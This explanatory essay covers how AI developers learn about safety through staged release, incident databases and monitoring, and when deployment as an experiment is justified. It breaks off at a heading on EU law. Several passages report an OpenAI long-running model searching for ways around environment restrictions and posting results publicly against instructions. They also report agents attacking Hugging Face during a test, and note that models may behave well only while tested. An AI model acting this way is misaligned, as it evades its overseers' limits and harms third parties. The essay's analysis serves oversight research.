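Attackers may choose to wait until a rollout is complete. Someone who discovers a jailbreak while only a few thousand people have the model has good reason to keep it secret until general release, because the developer is watching closely and can fix the problem easily, and there may be little to steal yet. An early stage with few attacks is therefore weak evidence about misuse. Bug bounties help because they pay people to attack early.

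A small stage can't reveal some effects, such as cover letters becoming less useful to employers, no matter who takes part. A short stage can also miss later changes in how people feel, such as the fading appeal of the warm chatbots in the four-week trial.

### Why stages get shorter

Every week in a restricted stage costs a developer sales, and some customers may move to a rival. Competition also reduces the benefit of waiting. Anthropic wrote in April that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread to other developers. If a rival releases a comparable model after eight weeks, a twelve-week restriction gives defenders a head start of only eight weeks.

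A developer under competitive pressure may admit more users to a shorter stage. This can still reveal rare failures that appear immediately, because a million messages in a day are roughly as informative as a million in a month. But it can miss slow harms and attackers who are waiting for the general release. Google may have learned what it wanted to know about Carbon in 13 days, so the short stage isn't proof of competitive pressure.

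Nolla can't shorten its stages in this way. Their minimum lengths add up to 12 weeks, so it can't reach the third stage before late December 2026, and it still needs the state's written approval.

### Published weights can't be withdrawn

A developer can go back to an earlier stage only while it controls the model. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete existing copies or make people replace them. If OpenAI had released the weights of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, people who liked its flattery could still be using it.

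The best-known attempt to release weights in stages was OpenAI's with GPT-2, a 2019 language model. InfoQ (2026) reports that when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, people on Reddit asked whether the talk about Mythos was hype and recalled that OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2 over safety concerns.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It then released larger versions in steps and published the largest in November. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller models and work on detecting machine-written text.

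However, if people had misused the medium-sized model, OpenAI could have held back the next size but could not have recalled the medium one. It also could not see what people did with their copies, so it relied on others to notice misuse. Because the largest model was the most capable, a lack of reported misuse of the smaller ones was limited evidence that it would be safe to publish.

A developer can get some of the benefits of a staged rollout by offering a model through its own service for a few months before publishing the weights. This would reveal everyday faults while the developer can still fix them. But it would only test the model with the service's filters and account checks in place, and people who download the weights can run the model without either.

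## What can incident reports and monitoring prove?

Once a model is in general use, its developer learns about failures mainly from incident reports and monitoring. Incident reports come from people who notice that something went wrong and tell the developer, a journalist or a regulator. Monitoring means continually searching usage records, usually with another AI model that flags suspicious conversations or actions. Both methods miss failures, so their results mean little without an estimate of how many they miss.

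A single verified report is enough to refute a claim that a failure never happens. Together with a figure for exposure (the amount of use), reports also give a minimum failure rate. For example, 200 verified failures in 10 million uses mean that the system failed at least once per 50,000 uses on average. Reports don't give a maximum rate, because other failures may have gone unnoticed. They can therefore show that a system fails more often than its developer claimed, but a lack of reports doesn't show that the claim is true.

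### Correcting a count

The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

R = E × r × d

Here E is exposure, r is the true failure rate per use, and d is the share of failures that somebody detects and reports. To find r, one has to divide R by both E and d. In this invented example, reported incidents double while use grows fivefold:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 100 | 200 |
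| Uses | 1 million | 5 million |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 100 | 40 |
| Share of incidents detected | 50% | 20% |
| True incidents | 200 | 1,000 |
| True incidents per million uses | 200 | 200 |

If incident reports double while use grows fivefold, a newspaper that counts reports would conclude that the problem has doubled, and the developer could divide by use and announce a 60% improvement. But if the share of incidents detected fell from 50% to 20%, the rate of incidents per use is unchanged and the system is as safe as before.

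Changes in detection can easily change incident counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, describes two opposite biases in counts based on news reports. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but each failure gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. Underreporting is probably much the larger problem, according to the paper. Companies' own figures have a different bias. If a company doubles the staff who look for abuse, it may ban twice as many accounts even if the rate of abuse stays the same.

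Exposure is easiest to measure where use has a natural unit, such as the mile, but even there official data often omit it. American car-safety regulators collect reports of crashes involving automated driving. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the counts aren't adjusted for distance driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes. They contrast these data with a study that compared crash rates over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with those of human drivers. That study supports a much stronger claim, provided that the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions. It also relied on mileage records from Waymo, which had an interest in the result. Outsiders who want to calculate a chatbot's failure rate must likewise rely on its developer, since only the developer knows how many conversations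 it handled.

### Did chatbots get safer for people in crisis?

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate exposure from harm using public data. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users came for support. Their estimates were:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
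|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Of these, conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

On these figures, more people received harmful replies in 2025, but the average conversation was safer. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they found a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, a 10% probability that both had grown, and a 32% probability that the data were too uncertain to say.

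The result is weaker than the table suggests. Nobody had counted these conversations, so the estimate starts from the number of ChatGPT users, scales it up to cover other chatbots, and applies OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to both years. It then multiplies by the failure rates OpenAI reported for its successive models, which fell from about 60% to 8%, to get the number of harmful replies. Exposure appears in both rows and mostly cancels out, so the result mainly reflects OpenAI's own account of how much its models improved, extended to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI also measured those failure rates on deliberately challenging conversations, so 4 million is probably too high.

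Still, the exercise shows how little of this kind of harm reaches the public record. The same researchers found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in one large incident database. In another, after removing duplicates and general news stories, they found one case for 2024 and three for 2025. Some of these cases were suicides, which matter far more individually than an average bad reply. But a sixfold rise in database entries can't be used to infer a trend across millions of conversations.

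### What the incident databases count

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recounts starting the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018 because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group them into incidents. The database covers alleged harms and near harms, so its entries aren't necessarily proven. By mid-2026 it had 1,460 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named people supplied 84% of the submissions, mostly by sending in articles they happened to read.

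The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident if AI contributed to harm, a hazard if it plausibly could, or neither. By December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards.

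Differences in method account for much of the gap between 1,460 and 19,500. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the OECD monitor, hazards made up 37% of its entries. One recent entry concerns a warning that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices, rather than a malfunction. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. If someone dies in March and the family sues in October, the monitor may count two events.

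The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by news coverage partly corrects for growing press interest in AI, but not for how much AI is used. The figure would also fall if the press ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if no system had become safer.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass through to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and record the incident. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If 70% of the incidents reaching each of these six filters passed it, only about 12% of all incidents would enter the database.

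Some harms are much more likely to be reported than others. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in English almost certainly will be, while a credit-scoring system that marks down certain postcodes in a country with few reporters probably won't. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, had no accounts directly from children. It acknowledges that its sources favour sudden, alarming events and undercount slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

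Big companies also receive more attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. OpenAI, which was outside the main sample because it doesn't file such disclosures, was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. OpenAI's products are unusually popular and reporters often write about them, so this count doesn't show that the products are unusually dangerous.

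Developers could provide better evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, while developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. McGregor says they rarely share it because an opposing lawyer could use a frank account of how a product hurt someone, so companies prefer to keep "incident analogues" such as bug reports and user complaints, which don't use the word "harm".

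Incident reporting in aviation, the usual model, is also incomplete. According to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), investigators had published final reports on only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023, and pilots interviewed in Greece said that fear of blame discouraged them from reporting incidents. News attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as such accidents became rarer. But a crashed airliner is hard to overlook, so aviation's count of serious accidents is far more complete than any count of serious AI failures.

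### How drug regulators find rare side effects

Drug regulators have relied on incomplete reports for decades. A trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000, so regulators keep looking after they approve a drug. They usually work in three steps:

1. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send in spontaneous reports of suspected side effects.
2. Analysts search the reports for signals, combinations of drug and side effect that turn up more often than expected.
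3. Researchers run follow-up studies to find out whether the drug is the cause and how large the risk is.

A common way to detect a signal is the proportional reporting ratio. If 3% of all reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. Both percentages come from the reports themselves, so the calculation doesn't need exposure data, but it also can't give the risk to a patient. A news story about the drug and liver failure could raise the ratio by prompting more reports.

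The American rotavirus vaccine RotaShield is an example of how the steps work together. In trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 infants who received a placebo. That difference could easily have been due to chance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed the vaccine in August 1998.

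By early July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by then, and roughly 15 infants would have developed the condition by chance within a week of a dose. The reports still suggested a problem, because doctors report only some of the cases they see and because most of the reported cases had followed the first dose, which chance would not explain. Health officials recommended suspending use of the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

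The follow-up study compared 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 without it. It found that the odds of the condition were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose. The extra risk came to about one case per 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants. Spontaneous reports had pointed to a possible problem, but investigators could not have calculated that figure from them.

AI developers and regulators could copy much of this. They could treat a cluster of reports about one model as a signal, compare it with how often the same problem occurs among people who don't use the model, and then commission a proper study. In other respects the analogy fails:

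- A vaccine stays the same from one month to the next, while developers keep changing models and their instructions. By the time a year-long study of a chatbot is finished, its subject may no longer be on sale.
- A vaccine has a fixed dose and a date. Many people use a chatbot every day, so there is no "week after the first dose" to examine, and an hour spent on tax questions is a different exposure from an hour spent on suicidal thoughts.
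- Doctors are trained to recognise side effects, and hospitals keep medical records that the manufacturer doesn't control. For a chatbot, the developer often holds the only record of what happened.

Even in medicine, AI products often lack monitoring after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for it. The paper proposes checking suspected declines in performance with statistical tests that have stated error rates, so that a hospital knows how often its monitoring will raise a false alarm or miss a real decline.

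### What NIST found missing

The US standards institute NIST surveyed the field of monitoring in a report with the number AI 800-4, published in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with over 250 participants. They give three reasons for monitoring a system after release: to confirm that it works reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs and gradual changes in performance, and to find unexpected consequences of using it in new settings. They also sort monitoring into six categories:

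| Category | Question | Some of the gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few datasets with known correct answers, and difficulty detecting decline |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little research on how users and systems change each other |
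| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Difficulty detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of violations of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit, and incident logs that miss widely spread harm |

The categories matter because evidence from one is of little use in assessing another. For example, a chatbot can run without interruption and answer accurately while its users become more dependent on it.

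Several problems affect all six. There are no trusted standards for what to measure or how, companies have little incentive to share what they find, and thorough monitoring is expensive. The most basic problem in measuring a failure rate may be the shortage of known correct answers. Before release, testers can write questions whose answers they know, but once users are asking their own questions, somebody has to work out whether each reply was right before counting the failures.

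The report is a survey of expert opinion, so it shows what practitioners find difficult but not how often those difficulties cause monitoring to fail. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, which may mean that researchers are neglecting a problem that practitioners repeatedly face.

### Why most alerts are false

A monitor can be accurate and still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose one in 100,000 conversations is harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful conversations and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the results would be:

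| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | about 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | about 99.9 million |

Only 900 of about 100,900 alerts (0.9%) are correct. Harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones that even a tiny error rate among them produces over a hundred false alarms for every correct alert. If each alert took two minutes to review, the developer would need about 420 reviewers working eight-hour days.

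A monitor that caught every harmful conversation would still be right in only 1% of its alerts, but cutting false alarms tenfold would raise that share to about 8%. The alerts could also go to a second, more careful monitor. If it kept 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would get a manageable 810 real cases and 1,000 false ones a day. But the two monitors together would miss 190 harmful conversations a day instead of 100.

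Because harmful conversations are rare, a monitor's results on a test set can also mislead. If half of the test conversations were harmful, 99.9% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. Developers should therefore publish the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, along with an estimate of how common the harm is in real traffic.

The number of alerts is an even worse measure of harm. In the example, the monitor flags about 0.1% of conversations, a hundred times the true rate of harm. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for this:

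true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

But the correction is extremely sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the developer believed that rate was 0.099% instead of 0.1%, the estimated rate of harm would double. Reviewing a random sample of alerts is more reliable. If reviewers checked 10,000 alerts and found 89 real cases, the developer could infer that the day's alerts contained about 900 in total.

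### Checking what the monitor did not flag

Reviewing a monitor's alerts gives no information about the harmful conversations it missed. A monitor that caught 10% of harmful conversations could have the same share of correct alerts as one that caught 90%. To find out how much a monitor misses, someone has to check a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

Sampling unflagged conversations works well for common failures. If a model makes up facts in one unflagged conversation in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 should contain about ten cases. But in the example above, one unflagged conversation in a million is harmful, so a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing any. By the rule of three, finding none would show only that the monitor misses fewer than about 30,000 harmful conversations a day. To lower that bound to 100, reviewers would have to read 3 million conversations without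 finding a harmful one.

Developers can find more missed cases by using the monitor's scores to choose which conversations to sample. If 90 of the 100 missed cases are among the million conversations that came closest to triggering an alert, a sample of 100,000 from that group should contain about nine. Reviewers must still sample low-scoring conversations, because a kind of harm that the monitor doesn't detect at all will get low scores.

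User complaints can help estimate how many harmful conversations a monitor misses. If users complain about 50 harmful conversations and the monitor had flagged 30 of them, this suggests that it catches about 60%. If it flagged 900 real cases in total, the true number would then be about 1,500. Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture. It assumes that the two sources are independent, which is doubtful here. Shocking replies are probably more likely both to draw complaints and to be flagged, which would make the 60% estimate too high. Complaints also miss cases where the user wanted the harmful reply, such as instructions for making a weapon.

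Developers can also run the monitor on past cases of known misbehaviour, but these include only the cases that someone found. A search can look complete and still miss incidents. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its agents found three incidents but missed a fourth, which someone found when looking again for another reason.

### Monitoring may get harder

The UK's AI Security Institute uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody understands their limits well. Some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

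This already seems to be happening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that since May the institute has used its pre-release tests to track the properties that make models monitorable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

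This means d can change with every new model. If alerts halve after an upgrade, the new model may misbehave half as often, or the monitor may catch half as large a share of its misbehavior. The developer can't tell which from the alerts alone, and would need to measure the monitor's catch rate again for each model, on tasks where it knows from other evidence what the model did.

### Private conversations and models nobody can watch

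The best way to estimate what a monitor misses is to review a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag, but this conflicts with users' privacy. In the example, a sample of 3 million would contain about three harmful conversations. The rest would belong to people who had done nothing wrong, and some would concern their illnesses or marriages.

A developer can reduce the intrusion by having a model read the sample and report only totals. Anthropic's Clio tool, for instance, reports general patterns of use, though Rao and colleagues note that it can't establish for certain what users intended. The model may also overlook the same harms as the monitor. Asking users for permission avoids secret reading, but people with something to hide will refuse.

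Sharing records with outside researchers is harder still. Conversation logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers often forbid sharing the logs. Removing names isn't always enough, since the times and details in an incident report can identify someone.

When people run a model on their own computers, its developer has no logs to search. Download counts are a poor measure of exposure, because one copy may serve a company of 10,000 people while another sits unused on a laptop. The developer therefore knows neither E nor d, and has to rely on victims, police and journalists to report failures.

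Surveys can fill part of this gap. Mengesha and colleagues recommend them for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, and for harms too private for people to report. A survey can estimate how many teenagers have been the target of a deepfake, including those who never reported it. But victims seldom know which model made the image, so the survey can't show whether a particular developer's safeguards worked.

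## When is it acceptable to learn about safety by deploying?

A developer who can't verify a safety property before release can still release the model and watch what happens. This exposes people to a risk partly to find out how large it is. Doing so is clearly acceptable when a chatbot may be slightly too talkative, but clearly not when a model may help people make a pathogen. People disagree about the cases in between, and about which AI systems belong there.

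### The Collingridge dilemma

To prevent a technology from doing harm, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they can rarely do both at once. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, he added, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

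A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, traces the problem to how technologies spread. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only as people use it widely and build social and economic processes around it. Those processes then make the technology hard to change.

Suppose a company gives its companion chatbot a permanent memory. Engineers could easily remove it in the first week, but nobody would know yet whether it makes users lonelier. Researchers may know after three years, but by then millions of people will have a companion that remembers them, and for some, removing the memory would feel like losing a friend.

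Software developers can avoid part of the dilemma by withdrawing faulty updates quickly and by replaying old conversations through a new model to find some faults before release. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But neither method helps much with effects that take years to appear or losses that a rollback cannot reverse.

### Iterative deployment: learning from weaker systems

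OpenAI argues for iterative deployment, releasing a series of gradually stronger systems and using what goes wrong with each to make the next one safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that it wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios by deploying less powerful versions first. Gradual release would also give people and institutions time to adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are relatively low. Developers can't carry out this adaptation in a laboratory. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time".

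The case for learning about safety by deploying depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes two ways of reaching artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. If it arrives in a sudden jump, developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to require. If it is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI now holds this second view, under which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

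OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of learning about safety by deploying. During limited internal use of a long-running model, staff saw kinds of failure that their tests had missed. They paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions instead of judging each action separately. When they replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases that the safeguards still missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

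OpenAI accepts that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits, and says it might then restrict the model to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. But according to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the company's account of iterative deployment subtly favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This matters for properties that nobody can verify in advance, because such evidence would seldom exist before release.

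### Conditional release: treating deployment as an experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that introducing a technology whose effects are largely unknown is already an experiment on society, and he wants to make that experiment "more deliberate and responsible". He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to assess its risks and benefits from that experience. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this way, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not.

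A technology can be experimental in some respects and not in others. People have run nuclear reactors for over 50 years, but have very little experience of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, developers have plenty of experience with chatbots that make up facts, but none with adults who grew up with an AI companion.

Van de Poel compared three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted their requirements to technology. The result is a list of 16 conditions:

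| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 1. Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks and benefits first. 2. Monitor data and risks while protecting privacy. 3. Be able and willing to adapt or stop. 4. Contain risks as far as reasonably possible. 5. Scale up deliberately. 6. Stay flexible and avoid lock-in. 7. Don't undermine resilience. |
| Do good | 8. Have reason to expect social benefits. 9. Divide responsibilities clearly. |
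| Respect autonomy | 10. Inform the people affected. 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. 12. Let the people affected influence the experiment. 13. Let them withdraw. |
| Be just | 14. Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further, or make sure they particularly benefit. 15. Share hazards and benefits fairly. 16. Reverse any harm, or compensate for it if that is impossible. |

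A developer could turn these conditions into a rule to release an AI model only where its failures will be bounded, noticed and reversible. This rule is stricter than van de Poel's position. He allows compensation for irreversible harm, and says that stronger moral reasons can override any of the conditions.

Utah's acne pilot comes close to meeting the strict rule because it has a short list of treatments and physician reviews. A general chatbot is much harder to fit to the rule because its developer can't list everything people will use it for.

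The first condition also rules out the common excuse that no test exists for a property. If a developer could build one at reasonable cost, it should do so before releasing the model to the public. Deployment is easier to justify for effects that don't exist until people use the system.

*Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, a textbook chapter summary from Oxford University Press, notes that nobody has formally tested the idea of treating technologies as continuing social experiments, at least not in an institution. The conditions for such experiments may seem sensible in principle but still fail when a company has a launch date to meet.

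### Refusal: not building what nobody can verify

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to stop some AI systems from being built. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, Casar says cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and Sanders calls for a law to "ban the creation of systems that humanity cannot fully control". Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let company leaders make their technology more advanced when they admit they don't fully understand it.

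According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September 2026, but that Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

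*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes a speech from early December in which Sanders conceded that the fears might be misplaced but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." This is reasonable when the losses are very unequal. A society that wrongly holds back a safe system can still release it later, but it may not survive releasing a catastrophic one.

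The supporters also have a good reason to restrict development and not just release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test inside OpenAI, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have covered them.

Sanders' comparisons are less convincing. He pointed out that states shut down restaurants that make their customers sick, and that the government would investigate a company whose toys injured children. In both cases, the authorities act after the harm, which is a form of learning by deployment. The case for refusing AI also depends on whether the harm could be too large to learn from afterwards.

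The new agency would face the same limits of testing as the developers, so it could not verify a property that only real use can reveal. It would have to either keep the pause indefinitely or accept some unverified risk and allow conditional release, with a public body in charge.

### Do early failures resemble later ones?

Releasing weak systems is a low-risk way to learn about strong ones if both fail in similar ways. OpenAI's long-running model is mixed evidence for this approach. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction on their environment, but the new one often kept looking for a way around it. Experience with the earlier models had therefore not led OpenAI to build tests that would catch this behaviour, but limited use of the new model revealed it before OpenAI widened access. The episode supports a cautious first stage for each new model more than it supports relying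 on old models to predict what new ones will do.

OpenAI says that lessons from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for future ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi considered the company's explanation of its approach strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. The assumption of gradual progress is especially important because experience is most useful when each new system is only slightly stronger than the last.

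The steps between systems could get larger if AI does more of the work of building AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about this and has called for a "speed limit". Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. That is enough time to find common failures, but not most of those that develop slowly.

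Better models may also fail less visibly. Developers who catch a weak model cheating clumsily learn to look for clumsy cheating, but a stronger model may recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Early failures are useful only if people act on them. OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began and let the evaluation continue.

### Can anyone undo the harm?

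Withdrawing a model, which is impossible once its weights are published, doesn't undo what the model has already done. During tests in 2026, OpenAI's long-running model posted a result on a public website, although it had been told to share results only on the company's internal chat. Staff quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

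The model posted only a faster way to train a small language model, so little harm resulted. If it had posted customers' medical records, other people would still have had copies after an equally quick response. Whether a release is reversible therefore depends on what the model knows and can access, as well as on whether engineers can switch it off.

Harm can also become harder to reverse over time, as Collingridge argued. A school that has used an AI tutor for a month can return to its old timetable. After five years, it may have hired fewer teachers and thrown out the textbooks, so withdrawing the tutor would itself cause harm.

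### Who agreed to the risk?

Medical researchers normally ask each participant for informed consent. Some writers on engineering ethics proposed the same for new technology, but van de Poel argued that it doesn't work well there. Nobody can identify everyone a technology will affect, and asking each of them would give every individual a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. The information people need to consent may also not exist. Developers who deploy a model to learn its failure rate can't avoid this last problem, because they can't tell users the rate beforehand.

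Van de Poel proposes replacing individual consent with collective approval, along with rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, to keep a majority from sacrificing a few people. A ChatGPT user can withdraw by closing the account, but job applicants who write their own cover letters can't withdraw from a market full of AI-written ones. Hugging Face's customers had no say in OpenAI's test.

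Altman also wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI, but developers still make most release decisions. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. This result makes it hard to argue that the public has tacitly accepted the risk, and it strengthens the case for a legislature to make the decision, whatever it decides. It doesn't show that Americans want a ban, because people sometimes accept serious risks for large benefits.

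### What does withholding a model cost?

Refusing to release a model can also do harm. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, says that AI is already speeding up science, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. If a pause delays a treatment by a year, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. But existing models could keep providing benefits during a pause on developing new ones, so the pause would forgo only the benefits that new models would have added, and nobody knows how large those are.

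Withholding a model also limits what developers can learn about it and its effects. Anthropic learned that patching was the bottleneck in software security only because it had given Mythos Preview to organisations with software to patch. But a delay gives researchers time to build missing tests, and deployment simulation shows that such tests can provide some of the evidence that would otherwise come from use.

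The hardest objection to refusal is that others may not refuse. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. If only the careful developers stop, less careful ones may build superintelligence first. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but Congress can't make other countries agree.

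Developers now hold back more than the 2023 argument suggests. In its November statement, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. According to Landymore, Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The companies and the bill's sponsors still disagree about how long to wait and who should decide when the wait is over.

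### When a limited release is worth the risk

A small calculation shows how the size of the possible loss affects the decision. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is sound, in which case releasing it to everyone is worth $100 million. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which after a full release would cause an irreversible loss of $2 billion. (All the figures are invented.) In millions of dollars, releasing it to everyone immediately is worth

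0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110

Not releasing it is worth zero, so without more evidence the developer should hold it back.

The developer could instead start with a limited release. If the model is flawed, there is a 90% chance that someone notices in time and the developer withdraws it without loss. There is a 2% chance that the flaw causes the loss during the limited release, and an 8% chance that nobody notices and the loss follows the full release. The overall probability of the loss is then 10% of 10%, or 1%, and the plan is worth

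0.9 × 100 − 0.01 × 2,000 = +70

Economists call this gain the value of information. The evidence from the limited release is worth $70 million, because without it the best choice was worth nothing. Now suppose that the irreversible loss is $20 billion and everything else stays the same:

0.9 × 100 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −110

The limited release is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is a loss of $9 billion.

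Better monitoring could help. If it caught every flaw that would otherwise go unnoticed, only the 2% chance of a loss during the limited release would remain, and the plan would be worth $50 million even if the potential loss were $20 billion. But if the potential loss exceeded $45 billion, even monitoring that good would not be enough. The developer would have to make the limited release itself safer or find evidence beforehand that the flaw is less likely.

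The result also depends heavily on the 10% chance of a flaw, which is a guess if nobody can test for it. With a 4% chance, the limited release would be worth $16 million despite the possible loss of $20 billion. A hopeful developer and a worried senator could agree on every other number and reach opposite decisions. They could also disagree about the value of holding back, which would be negative if it let a more careless rival take the market.

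The developer may also not pay for the whole loss. If paying $2 billion would bankrupt it, it has a financial reason to use that figure even when everyone else would lose $20 billion. It would then expect to gain $70 million from a limited release that has an expected net cost to society of $110 million.

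## What does the law require developers to monitor and report?

A developer that doesn't pay for all the harm its model causes has little reason to publicise the model's failures. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require developers to report some failures, and the White House now demands reports too. Most of these rules apply only after something has gone wrong, and very few require developers to measure how often failures occur.

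Some of the rules are binding, so an authority can punish a developer for breaking them. Others are voluntary, and at least one is hard to classify.

### The European Union

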